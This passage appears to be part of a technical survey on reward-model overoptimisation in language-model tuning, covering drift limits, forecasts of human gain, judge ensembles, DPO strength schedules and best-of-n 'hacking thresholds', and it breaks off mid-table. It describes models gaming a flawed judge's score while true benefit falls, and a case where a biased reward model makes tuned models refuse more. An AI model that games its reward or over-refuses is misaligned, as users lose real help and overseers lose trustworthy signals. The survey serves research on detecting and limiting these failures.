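The same sample works for every $\beta$, and the scores alone are enough to estimate $D$. A developer can therefore use the judge's score in place of $b$ to plot the best attainable score against drift, without any training or human ratings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reports that these estimates usually settle with fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, but more slowly when $\beta$ is small.

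Forecasting is difficult at small $\beta$ because a few high-scoring answers dominate the sums. If a developer samples 100 answers in the example above, answer C is missing 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time and appears twice 18% of the time. If A and B keep their usual proportions, the forecast gain at $\beta=0.5$ is 0.46 without C, 0.19 if C appears once and about zero if it appears twice. At $\beta=0.25$, the forecast from a sample without C is a gain of 0.66, but the tilt would lower benefit by 0.58.

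A large chi-squared divergence is a warning sign of this problem. A weighted sample of $n$ answers is roughly as informative as $n/(1+\chi^2)$ unweighted ones. In the example, this effective sample size is 25% of $n$ at $\beta=0.5$ and 2.4% at $\beta=0.25$. If scores are normal, the fraction is $e^{-2D}$, so 1,000 weighted answers are equivalent to about 135 unweighted ones at $D=1$ nat and fewer than three at $D=3$ nats.

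The estimated drift also cannot exceed $\log n$, however small $\beta$ is, because the most extreme reweighting puts all the weight on one sampled answer. The limit is 6.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 9.2 for 10,000. At that limit, the formula gives only the benefit of the top-scoring answer in the sample.

### How close real methods come

No method can raise the judge's score more than the tilt does at a given drift, and actual training may raise it much less. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* compared three methods with the estimated limit on two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model had to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harm, and in the other, a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. The researchers tried 13 or 15 combinations of settings for each training algorithm. The table gives the largest gain in the judge's score within the range of drift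 that the estimate covered.

| Task | Drift covered (nats) | Estimated limit | Best-of-n | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | up to 9.1 | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summaries | up to 8.0 | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n was close to the limit throughout. The best GRPO runs reached 73% to 77% of the maximum and the best PPO runs 55% to 75%. (The two best PPO runs on summaries were so noisy that the paper plots a third, which reached 0.187.)

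Under strong optimisation, best-of-n and the limit agree partly because of how the limit was estimated. The estimate used 10,000 answers per prompt and $n$ went up to 10,000, so both end up picking roughly the highest-scoring answer out of 10,000. The shortfall of GRPO and PPO is harder to attribute to the estimation method, and it means that a forecast based on the tilt will tend to overestimate how much training raises the judge's score.

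These gains are all measured in the score that the methods were optimising. When the judge is flawed, a method can fall short of the limit without giving less benefit, as best-of-8 did in the three-answer example.

### Averaging judges, in theory

The covariance identity also leads to a theorem about ensembles. Suppose all scores are bounded and $k$ reward models are drawn independently from a population whose average score for each answer equals that answer's true benefit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that tuning on the mean of the $k$ scores then achieves a benefit within about a constant times $1/\sqrt k$ of what tuning on the true benefit would achieve.

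The proof first bounds the shortfall for any judge by

$$\frac{W}{\beta}\times(\text{standard deviation of benefit})\times(\text{root-mean-square error of the judge}),$$

where $W$ limits how much tuning can multiply an answer's probability. If scores lie between $-M$ and $M$, $W$ is at most $e^{2M/\beta}$. Averaging $k$ independent errors then divides the last factor by $\sqrt k$.

The theorem gives a rate, but its constant is too large for the bound to be useful in deciding how many judges to train. With scores between −1 and 1, $\beta=0.5$, and both the standard deviation and the error equal to 0.5, the bound for $k$ judges is $27/\sqrt k$. Getting the bound below 0.1 would take about 75,000 judges, though far fewer might be enough in practice.

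The assumption that the judges are right on average is a bigger problem because it rules out shared errors, the main reason real ensembles fail. The paper acknowledges this and gives an example of how such an error could arise. Suppose people compare refusals only with other refusals, and helpful answers only with other helpful answers. A reward model can then add any constant to the score of every refusal without fitting the comparisons any worse, since the constant cancels within each pair. The comparisons therefore don't determine how refusals score relative to helpful answers, but the effect of tuning depends exponentially on that difference. If the reward model adds one point to every refusal, then at $\beta=0.5$ the tilt makes refusals $e^2$, or about 7.4, times more likely relative to helpful answers.

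The paper proposes to remedy this by recording how much better one answer is, as well as which is better. Comparisons across the two groups would also help, as would human ratings on a single scale, which the covariance identity requires.

### A forecast from two numbers

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) introduces PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), which turns the identity into a forecast for small drifts. PACE summarises the relation between score and human rating in two coefficients.

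Let $h$ be an answer's human rating minus the average rating, let $z$ be its judge score in standard deviations from the average, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\beta$. The gain under the tilt is $\mathbb{E}[h e^{sz}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{sz}]$, with both averages over the reference model's answers. Expanding the exponentials for small $s$ gives

$$\text{gain}=s\,\mathbb{E}[hz]+\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathbb{E}[hz^2]+\dots,\qquad D=\tfrac12 s^2+\tfrac13 s^3\,\mathbb{E}[z^3]+\dots$$

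Solving the second series for $s$ gives $s=\sqrt{2D}-\tfrac23\mathbb{E}[z^3]\,D+\dots$, and substituting this into the first gives

$$\text{gain}\approx A\sqrt D+B D,\qquad A=\sqrt2\,\mathbb{E}[hz],\qquad B=\mathbb{E}[hz^2]-\tfrac23\,\mathbb{E}[hz]\,\mathbb{E}[z^3].$$

The neglected terms are of order $D^{3/2}$. (These coefficients have nothing to do with answers A and B in the example.)

$A$ measures how well score and rating agree overall. It equals $\sqrt2$ times their correlation times the standard deviation of the ratings, so the first term is the same gain as in the model with independent noise, but it doesn't require normality. $B$ describes how the curve starts to bend. Its first part is positive if answers with unusual scores, high or low, are better than average. The second part corrects for skewness. When the judge's scores have a long upper tail, each increase in $s$ adds more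 drift, so a given $D$ allows less optimisation.

In the three-answer example, $\mathbb{E}[hz]=0.379$, $\mathbb{E}[hz^2]=0.188$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^3]=1.085$. Therefore $A=0.536$ and $B=0.188-0.274=-0.086$. The forecasts compare with the true gains as follows.

| D (nats) | Forecast from $A$ alone | Forecast from $A$ and $B$ | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.169 | 0.161 | 0.151 |
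| 0.69 | 0.445 | 0.386 | 0.191 |
| 2.68 | 0.876 | 0.647 | −0.582 |

The forecast is good up to 0.10 nats, but it is twice the actual gain at 0.69 and has the wrong sign at 2.68. The coefficients come from the exact probabilities, so they have no sampling error. The harmful answer C is so rare in the reference model that it only modestly affects either coefficient.

$A$ and $B$ describe only the start of the curve, so extrapolating from them to the peak is unreliable. Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for best-of-n has the same two-term form and stayed accurate up to 10 nats, but they fitted its constants to measured curves that included the decline. Choi and colleagues publish coefficients for expert ratings of summary coherence, which average $A=1.090$ and $B=-0.094$. Extrapolating from these averages puts the peak at 34 nats, with a gain of 3.2 points. The average rating was already 3.4,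 so the predicted rating at the peak would be 6.6 on a scale that ends at 5.

### Tests on held-out ratings

Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on existing datasets of texts rated by several people. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, with ratings from five crowdworkers and three experts on four qualities. WMT contains machine translations, and OpenMEVA contains machine-written stories. In these tests, one person's ratings served as the judge's scores, and the average of the other people's ratings stood in for true benefit. A fourth test used GPT-4o as the judge of the SummEval summaries.

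They computed $A$ and $B$ from a random 30% of the texts, then reweighted the other 70% by the judge's scores and compared the actual change in the average human rating with the forecast. They repeated this for 50 random splits and tested drifts up to 0.10 nats on every collection. On SummEval, with either a person or GPT-4o as the judge, they also tested drifts up to 0.20 nats, and the forecast with both coefficients still had smaller errors than the simpler forecasts. The table gives the average error at 0.10 nats. The units differ between rows, so errors can only be compared within a row.

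| Data | Actual gain | Error with $A$ and $B$ | Error with $A$ alone | Error assuming independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| WMT | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| OpenMEVA | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The error from forecasting no gain would equal the full gain in the second column. Forecasts that use both coefficients are off by between 4% and 17% of the gain. The forecasts in the last column use only the spread of the ratings and of the scores, and assume that the judge's errors are unrelated to quality. For GPT-4o, this did worse than forecasting no gain, so a developer needs to measure how score and benefit vary together and can't infer it from how consistent the ratings are.

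PACE had no clear advantage over other ways of using the same ratings. One alternative, isotonic regression, estimates the average human rating at each judge score and requires only that it never fall as the score rises. Its error on SummEval, averaged over five drifts up to 0.10 nats, was 0.0117, against 0.0119 for PACE. The difference was statistically significant only on WMT, where isotonic regression was better by less than 1%. Reweighting the calibration texts directly, as the covariance identity suggests, did equally well. The two coefficients show why a forecast is high or low, but they don't make it more accurate. Isotonic regression, however, cannot predict overoptimisation, because its estimate of the human rating never falls as the judge score rises.

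$B$ is also much harder to estimate than $A$. Including $B$ cut the forecast's average error by 6% to 34%, but improved the forecast in only 56% to 67% of individual splits. In a quarter to a half of the splits, the uncertainty interval for $B$ included zero. When Choi and colleagues gave 1% of the OpenMEVA texts absurdly high judge scores, the new estimates of $B$ bore no relation to the original ones. They recommend reporting the forecast with and without $B$ in such cases, or restricting the forecast to smaller drifts. Adding a second expert rating for each summary reduced the average error in $B$ from 0.062 to 0.043.

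These tests are easier than a real forecast, partly because the calibration and test texts came from the same systems and often the same prompts. When Choi and colleagues applied coefficients from one collection to another, the forecasts still beat a forecast of no gain, but recalibrating on the new collection clearly improved them (from SummEval to WMT, the error fell from 0.044 to 0.026 in standardised units). The reweighting also ran across all prompts at once, so some of the gain may come from favouring texts on easier prompts. Tuning cannot produce a gain this way, because the tuned model has to answer every prompt it receives.

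### Best-of-2 is already too strong

The range they checked on every collection is very narrow. If scores are normally distributed, a drift of 0.10 nats raises the average score by only 0.45 standard deviations. Best-of-2, the weakest form of best-of-n, has a drift of 0.19 nats, which is outside that range. Choi and colleagues calculated the drift for 191 pairings of a judge with a human target, at 11 values of $n$ from 2 to 64. Only 4 of the 2,101 combinations were within 0.10 nats. All four were at $n=2$, with judges that gave 85% to 89% of the texts the same top score, so there was little to choose between.

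A developer could get inside the range by using best-of-2 for a random three quarters of requests and a single draw for the rest, which gives almost exactly 0.10 nats. Even then, the formula for the tilt does not strictly apply, because this rule depends on the ranking of the scores and not on their size.

### One test with a trained model

Choi and colleagues also tuned a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO. For each of 968 prompts, a reward model called Skywork picked the best and worst of eight answers, which were used as the preferred and rejected answers in training. A different reward model stood in for people. They estimated the coefficients from 32 reference answers to each of 99 prompts and tested the forecast on 200 other prompts.

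At an average drift of 0.040 nats, the stand-in's score rose by 0.021. The exact tilt with the same drift would have raised it by 0.042, so training achieved half the ideal gain. PACE's forecasts missed the actual gain by 0.017 on average, only slightly less than the 0.021 error from forecasting no gain.

Including $B$ brought the forecast closer to the actual gain, but partly by luck. It made the forecast of the ideal gain worse, and the resulting underestimate happened to cancel some of the shortfall in training. Of the 46 other forecasting methods and variants the researchers tried, 14 did better. They also reweighted 32 existing answers to each prompt by how much more likely the tuned model was to give them, instead of having it write new ones. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the forecast and suggests discounting its size heavily, but how heavily will depend on the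 training method.

### Choosing the largest defensible drift

Choi and colleagues propose a procedure for turning the forecast into a limit on drift. The developer first fixes the judge, the kind of human rating that counts as benefit, the optimisation method and the smallest gain worth having. The developer next estimates $A$ and $B$ from the rated answers and resamples those answers many times to measure the joint uncertainty of the two coefficients. A separate batch of answers, with judge scores but no human ratings, then shows how much drift the planned method would cause and how few answers would dominate the result.

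The limit is the largest $D$ that meets all of these conditions:

- the method can actually reach it, and it lies within the range of drifts where the forecast has been checked;
- the reweighted sample still has a reasonable effective size;
- the lower edge of a 95% band around the forecast, with an allowance for the neglected terms, stays above the smallest worthwhile gain at every checked drift up to $D$.

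Nobody has validated the coverage of that band, so the true gain might fall below it more than 5% of the time. The last condition also causes a problem when the smallest worthwhile gain is large. Gain is close to zero at very small drifts, so the condition fails at the first drift checked, even if a larger drift would easily meet the threshold. It would make more sense to apply the threshold only at the chosen $D$ and require just a positive gain at smaller drifts.

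If the band includes the threshold, the result is inconclusive. More ratings help if the uncertainty comes from the small sample, but not if the new prompts differ from the rated ones. Rating 300 answers a second time takes only 300 extra judgements. Each new judge needs new coefficients, but the same ratings can be reused as long as the answers and the meaning of the ratings stay the same.

The procedure cannot justify a drift of several nats, because nobody has checked its forecast at that distance. The identities suggest a way to extend it. The tilt's weights depend only on the judge's score, so a developer needs people only to estimate the average benefit of answers at each score. The judge could score many thousands of answers, and people could then rate a few hundred of them, mostly from the top of the scale. Having the judge score many more answers than people rate has some support.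 When Choi and colleagues let isotonic regression also use the judge's scores for the test texts, its error on SummEval fell from 0.0117 to 0.0091. They did not test ratings concentrated at the top, and such ratings would still miss errors too rare to appear among the scored answers.

### Dividing labels between people and biased judges

Human ratings are scarce, so developers often have a language model label additional comparisons when they train a reward model. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies which comparisons to give it. Even after developers correct the judge's average bias, the choice of comparisons can bring the bias back. Suppose a judge favours long answers. Across random pairs, length may be unrelated to accuracy, in which case the bias does not distort the estimate of how much people value accuracy.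 But if the longer answer is also the more accurate one in most of the selected pairs, the judge's preference for length looks like a preference for accuracy.

They model a person's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula and add an extra term for the judge's bias when the judge chooses. In the simplest case there is one feature that people value and one that biases the judge. Let $I_{\text{people}}$ and $I_{\text{judge}}$ be the statistical information in each set of labels about the value of the first feature, if the judge had no bias, and let $c$ be the correlation between the two features across the comparisons that the judge labels. The information that remains after estimating the bias is

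$$I=I_{\text{people}}+(1-c^2)\,I_{\text{judge}}.$$

A judge's label is worth 75% of an otherwise similar human label if $c=0.5$, but only 19% if $c=0.9$, so at $c=0.9$ about five judge labels replace one human label. A developer could compare these figures with the prices of the two kinds of label, or lower $c$ by choosing pairs in which length and accuracy vary separately. Du and colleagues' method chooses pairs this way and gives priority to the features that would most change the tuned model's answers.

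They tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers, using 17 language-model judges. They tried 15 combinations of numbers of labels, with 32 to 512 from humans and 256 to 1,024 from judges. They measured regret, which is how far the resulting tilt falls short of one based on a reward model fitted to separate human data.

| Labels used | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
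|---|---|---|
| People only | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| People, plus judge labels on random comparisons | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| People, plus judge labels chosen without allowing for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| People, plus judge labels chosen to allow for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Adding judge labels greatly reduced regret, and choosing them well reduced it further. Allowing for bias improved the selection method's results by 29%, and the improvement appeared in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. But the reward models used only two features per judge and predicted human choices barely better than chance. The best selection method raised their accuracy by 0.05 percentage points over random selection.

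The budgets also leave out the earlier human labels the method needs. To learn how the judges' choices deviate from people's, Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, many times more than the largest human budget in the test. In their simulations, the method did worse than ignoring the bias when there was too little earlier data. It did about as well when there were as many earlier comparisons as new judge labels, and better when there were twice as many.

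The experiment tests ways of choosing comparisons under fixed budgets, so it doesn't show how best to split money between people and judges. But a forecast of human gain needs at least some labels from people. If the ratings come from the same judge that the developer plans to optimise against, the covariance formula predicts only the rise in that judge's score.

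## Procedures for setting the strength, and how well they have been tested

A forecast like Choi and colleagues' can justify only very small drifts. A developer who wants to optimise more strongly has to try several strengths and measure the results, or use a procedure that adjusts the strength during training or when the model answers. Most of these procedures save computation or enforce a limit that the developer has already chosen. To choose that limit, the developer still needs a trusted measure of benefit, such as human verdicts or tests of correctness.

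### Trying several strengths and comparing

The most direct procedure is a sweep. The developer trains a model at each of several values of $\beta$, has people compare each model's answers with the reference model's on new prompts, and keeps the model with the highest win rate. Checkpoints saved during one long run can replace some of the separate runs, since penalised and unpenalised runs followed the same curve in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A sweep requires many human comparisons but no assumptions about the judge's errors.

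With $m$ independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/m}$, which is 6.25 percentage points at $m=64$. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of 8.8 points. If one setting's true win rate is 50% and another's is 53%, a developer with 64 comparisons of each will choose the worse one 37% of the time.

The usual standard for a reliable test is an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The true difference must then be 2.8 standard errors, so each setting needs

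$$m=2\times0.25\times\left(\frac{2.8}{0.03}\right)^2\approx4{,}400$$

comparisons. Choosing between two settings takes fewer verdicts than proving that they differ. About 900 comparisons of each give a 90% chance of choosing the better one. Comparing the two models' answers directly is also more efficient. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better one would win 53% of these comparisons, and about 2,200 verdicts in total would detect this, instead of 8,700.

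Published sweeps are often much smaller. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models with PPO and with an alternative called KLQ at a range of penalty weights. At each weight, GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' answers to 32 prompts, judging every pair in both orders. The resulting 64 verdicts are not independent. If the order never affected a verdict, the second verdict on each pair would add no information, and the standard error of the win rate would be 8.8 percentage points. KLQ won more often than PPO at every weight, which is better evidence for KLQ than any single win rate. But comparing the methods at the same weight doesn't show which weight is best.

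The judge's score in this sweep did not rise smoothly with drift, which Brown and colleagues attribute to noise in training. Collecting more verdicts cannot remove this noise, because the verdicts only measure the models the developer trained. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their human comparisons because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, the randomness between training runs.

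Choosing the setting with the highest measured win rate also exaggerates how good that setting is. Suppose ten settings all have a true win rate of 50%, and each gets 64 independent comparisons. The largest of ten normal errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the highest measured win rate will be about 60% on average. With 4,400 comparisons per setting, it would be about 51%. The developer should therefore measure the chosen model again on fresh comparisons. The exaggeration is usually smaller for checkpoints from one run, because their measured win rates tend to be too high or too low together.

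In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in their main comparison by evaluating every model at training step 30 instead of picking each model's best step. They trained models to use software tools and tested them on a public benchmark. One model scored 0.997 in its training environment and 45% on the benchmark, while models trained by another method scored 0.77 in training and 47.3% on the benchmark. The first model may not be worse, because the benchmark had only 200 questions and the first method was run only once. But its nearly perfect training score did not predict a better benchmark result, which is why a sweep needs to be judged by a test that was not used in training.

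### Holding drift at a target

To hold drift at a target $D^*$, the controller of Ziegler and colleagues computes the relative error after each training step, limits it to 20% in either direction, and changes $\beta$ by a tenth of the result:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D-D^*}{D^*},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

In one experiment the target drift was 8 nats. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and drift is 10 nats, the relative error is 0.25, which the limit reduces to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises to 0.102. If drift is instead 7 nats, the error is −0.125 and $\beta$ falls to 0.0988. Doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 steps, but the runs on this kind of task lasted nearly 2,000.

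Drift can overshoot the target early in a run. It begins at zero, so the controller lowers $\beta$ by 2% at every step. If the model needs 100 steps to get close to the target, $\beta$ will have fallen to about 13% of its initial value, and the controller may not be able to raise it quickly enough to prevent the overshoot.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a related failure in a PPO run with an adaptive controller that started at $\beta=0.05$. Midway through the run, the judge's score began to fall because the model had drifted so far that the penalty outweighed the score. Without a penalty, PPO reached a high score but drifted much further. The paper measured quality with the same judge it optimised against, so it can't show whether true benefit also fell.

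The controller needs no trusted labels while it runs, but the developer still has to choose its target. Sweeping over targets takes as many trusted labels as sweeping over $\beta$.

### Stopping at a score

A developer can also limit the judge's score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) consider judges that combine several reward models, each covering one aspect of quality. Each component is useful only up to a threshold score, and Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between the components strongly affect these thresholds. Their method adjusts the components' weights during training to keep each score from passing its threshold.

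With a single judge, the idea amounts to finding the model with the least drift whose mean score equals a threshold $\theta$:

$$\min_\pi\; D\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]=\theta.$$

The training program gives the score a weight $\mu$ and minimises $D-\mu(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\theta)$. It raises $\mu$ when the mean score is below the threshold $\theta$ and lowers it when the score is above. For a fixed $\mu$, the best model is the exponential tilt with $\beta=1/\mu$, so choosing a threshold is another way to choose $\beta$. In the three-answer example at the start, true benefit peaks at a mean score of 0.80. Setting $\theta$ to 0.80 gives $\beta=0.63$ and a benefit of 0.50, while setting it to 0.95 gives $\beta=0.5$ and a benefit of 0.47.

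Thresholds are more useful when there are several judges, because training can stop raising one score while it continues to raise another. This might have helped Bai and colleagues balance harmlessness and helpfulness. A score threshold might also transfer better between tuning methods than a drift limit, as the comparisons by Gao and colleagues suggest.

Finding the threshold is the most resource-intensive part of the method. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model. The researchers first trained models several times with no drift penalty, plotted the results against a gold model, and chose the most cautious of the thresholds they found. A developer who did this would already have much of the information a sweep provides. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose searching for the thresholds within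 a single run, which reduces training but still requires an outside evaluation to decide which threshold is better.

Moskovitz and colleagues report that their method improved evaluation results. Their original experiments used several rule-based scores, so the results are weak evidence about learned judges, whose errors may be less regular. A threshold applies only to the judge on which the developer measured it, because a retrained judge may use a different scale and make different mistakes.

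### Changing β during DPO

In DPO, a larger $\beta$ can make the model learn faster at first while keeping it closer to the reference model in the end. Let $M$ be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. Each recorded preference widens this gap with a force proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$. At $M=0$, this is 0.05 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.10 for $\beta=0.2$. Once the gap exceeds 8.8 nats, the force is stronger for the smaller $\beta$. At $M=30$ nats, it is 0.0047 for $\beta=0.1$ and 0.0005 for $\beta=0.2$.

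*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) introduces DualLoop-DPO, which changes $\beta$ in two ways. A fast adjustment multiplies $\beta$ by $1+4H$, where $H$ measures the model's uncertainty about the current batch of comparisons, so $\beta$ triples at $H=0.5$. A slow adjustment raises the underlying $\beta$ when a running average of drift is above a target and lowers it when the average is below. If drift stayed 50% above the target, the slow adjustment would increase the underlying $\beta$ by 0.5% per step, or 82% over the 120 steps of training.

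The two adjustments rest on conflicting explanations. Chai says that a high $\beta$ amplifies the updates and causes excessive drift, yet the method raises $\beta$ when drift is excessive. Raising $\beta$ makes sense late in a long run, when a larger value limits how far the gap can widen, but early on it could make drift worse.

Chai trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 300 pairs of answers, using one random seed. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the models' answers to 200 new prompts. DualLoop-DPO won 87% of comparisons with the untuned model and 86% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, which keeps $\beta$ fixed.

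These results are hard to reconcile with the sweep used to choose the fixed $\beta$. There, the fixed-$\beta$ model beat the untuned model in 92% of GPT-4o-mini's comparisons and 84% of Gemini's, an average of 88%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a method that beats the fixed-$\beta$ model 86% of the time should beat the untuned model about 98% of the time, but DualLoop-DPO beat it in only 87% of comparisons. The sweep used only 50 prompts, so some of the discrepancy may be noise. The judges may also have been responding to differences in style that a single quality score can't represent. The best fixed value, 0.2, was the largest of the three that Chai tried, so a larger one might have done better.

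Chai also compared DualLoop-DPO with two earlier methods. β-DPO adapts $\beta$ to the gaps in each batch, and ε-DPO controls drift by testing small perturbations. GPT-4o-mini preferred DualLoop-DPO to each of them about 91% of the time, but Gemini preferred it only 64% of the time. On safety prompts, every DPO variant did worse than the untuned model, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of its comparisons with that model. DualLoop-DPO needs no new labels during training, but this test provides little evidence about whether it finds a good strength for people.

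### Imitating other strengths without retraining

A sweep over $\beta$ normally requires a training run for each value. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to imitate the other values with one tuned model and its reference model. If the tuned model is the exponential tilt at $\beta$, then

$$\frac{r}{\beta}=\log\pi_\beta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\log Z.$$

The tilt at $\beta/w$ multiplies the score term by $w$. Substituting the first equation gives

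$$\log\pi_{\beta/w}=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\,\frac r\beta+\text{constant}=(1-w)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+w\log\pi_\beta+\text{constant}.$$

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mixing the two models' log-probabilities with weight $w$ therefore has the same effect as retraining at $\beta/w$. Setting $w=0$ gives the reference model, $w=1$ gives the tuned model, and $w=2$ gives the model we would get by retraining with half the penalty weight.

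The formula can be checked on the three-answer example. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, and the tilt at $\beta=0.5$ gives them 21%, 63% and 16%. For $w=0.5$, the square root of the product of each pair is 0.383, 0.427 and 0.040. Dividing these by their sum gives 45%, 50% and 5%, which are the probabilities under the tilt at $\beta=1$.

The formula is exact for whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time. In practice, the program mixes the two models' predictions for the next token, draws a token, and repeats. To reproduce the exact mixture, it would also have to multiply each candidate token's weight by

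$$\sum_{c}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)^{1-w}\,\pi_\beta(c)^{w},$$

where the sum covers every possible continuation $c$ after that token. For $w$ between 0 and 1, this factor is 1 if the two models would continue identically, and smaller if they would continue differently. There are far too many continuations to compute it.

Suppose both models begin an answer with "Yes" or "No" equally often, and continue identically after "Yes". After "No" there are two possible endings. The reference model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the tuned model gives them 10% and 90%. At $w=0.5$ the missing factor is 1 for "Yes" and 0.6 for "No". The exact mixture therefore begins with "Yes" 62.5% of the time, while the token-by-token version does so 50% of the time.

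The derivation also assumes that training reached the tilt, but real training often falls well short. Mixing then gives models between the reference model and the tuned model, which may differ from those that retraining would produce. Values of $w$ above 1 are riskier because they exaggerate whatever the tuning changed, including its mistakes. *DeRaDiff* (2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images, and reports that values between 0 and 1 are the most stable. A developer should therefore train the model at the strongest setting of interest and use mixing to explore weaker ones.

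Mixing roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate an answer. Once the developer has chosen $w$, they can avoid this overhead by retraining at $\beta/w$ or, as *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes, by training a single model to reproduce the mixed predictions. Mixing requires fewer training runs but just as many verdicts, because the developer still has to evaluate each value of $w$.

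### Finding the best n

For best-of-n, one set of rated answers can predict the result at every $n$. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each judge score with its percentile $u$ among the reference model's answers, from 0 to 1. Let $b(u)$ be the mean true benefit of answers at percentile $u$. The highest percentile among $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the mean benefit of best-of-n is

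$$f(n)=\int_0^1 b(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The *hacking threshold* is the point after which more draws reduce true benefit. Suppose, for example, that benefit equals the percentile $u$ up to $u=0.9$ and then falls linearly to zero at $u=1$. The integral then simplifies to $f(n)=9(1-0.9^n)/(n+1)$.

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean true benefit | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.14 |

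Here the threshold is $n=4$. Eight draws do at least as well as two, but 16 do slightly worse than no selection.

Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold by solving for the point where the slope of $f$ is zero. Integrating by parts shows what determines that slope:

$$f'(n)=\int_0^1 b'(u)\,u^n\,(-\log u)\,du.$$

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of $b$, and the weights move towards the top of the judge's scale as $n$ grows. Mean benefit therefore cannot change direction more often than $b$ does. If $b$ changes direction at most once, mean benefit can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

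The curve can have two turning points, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer has a benefit of 1 if its score is between the 50th and 95th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Mean benefit rises to 0.76 at $n=4$, falls to 0.09 near $n=80$, then rises to 0.95 at $n=3{,}000$. The slope is zero at troughs as well as peaks, and a curve's only turning point may be a trough, so the developer should always compare the solution with other values of $n$.

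The calibration requires a judge score and a trusted score for each answer in the sample. About 63% of the answers that best-of-n selects come from the judge's top $1/n$. If people rate 1,000 randomly chosen answers, only about 16 will be in the judge's top 1/64, so the forecast for $n=64$ will be very uncertain. HedgeTune therefore works best with a gold judge that can score many answers, or with human ratings concentrated on the answers the judge scores highest.

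The same approach applies to softer selection rules. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$. Increasing $\lambda$ helps as long as score and benefit covary positively among the selected answers, so the best $\lambda$ is where their covariance reaches zero. If the judge is wrong throughout, the best $\lambda$ is 0, which picks one of the draws at random. Best-of-Poisson varies the number of draws at random around a chosen average. When scores are evenly spread, its drift is within 0.007 nats of the drift of the exponential tilt with the same mean score. A developer could use Best-of-Poisson to try different strengths of the tilt without training a model.

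Khalaf and colleagues first generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and defined the true reward so that it disagreed with the judge only near the top. When they disagreed on the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n, starting from around 50 draws. They then tested 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, using small trained judges and a larger reward model to provide the gold score. Where overoptimisation occurred, they could find the peak for every selection rule. The tests support the method when gold scores are plentiful, but they do not show how well it works with a few hundred human ratings.

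### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep $n$ large and correct the judge's scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the reference model. The network predicts these features badly for unusual answers, so they use its error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. Best-of-n then selects the answer with the highest value of the judge's score minus $\lambda$ times this error. Training the network requires prompts but no labels. Yu and colleagues argue that limits on the whole distribution, such as those based on the chi-squared divergence, are too conservative because they penalise all unusual answers equally.

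They tested the method on maths and reasoning questions with known answers, using a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best $n$ and at $n=512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K (maths), best and final | MATH-500, best and final | BBH-Hard (reasoning), best and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
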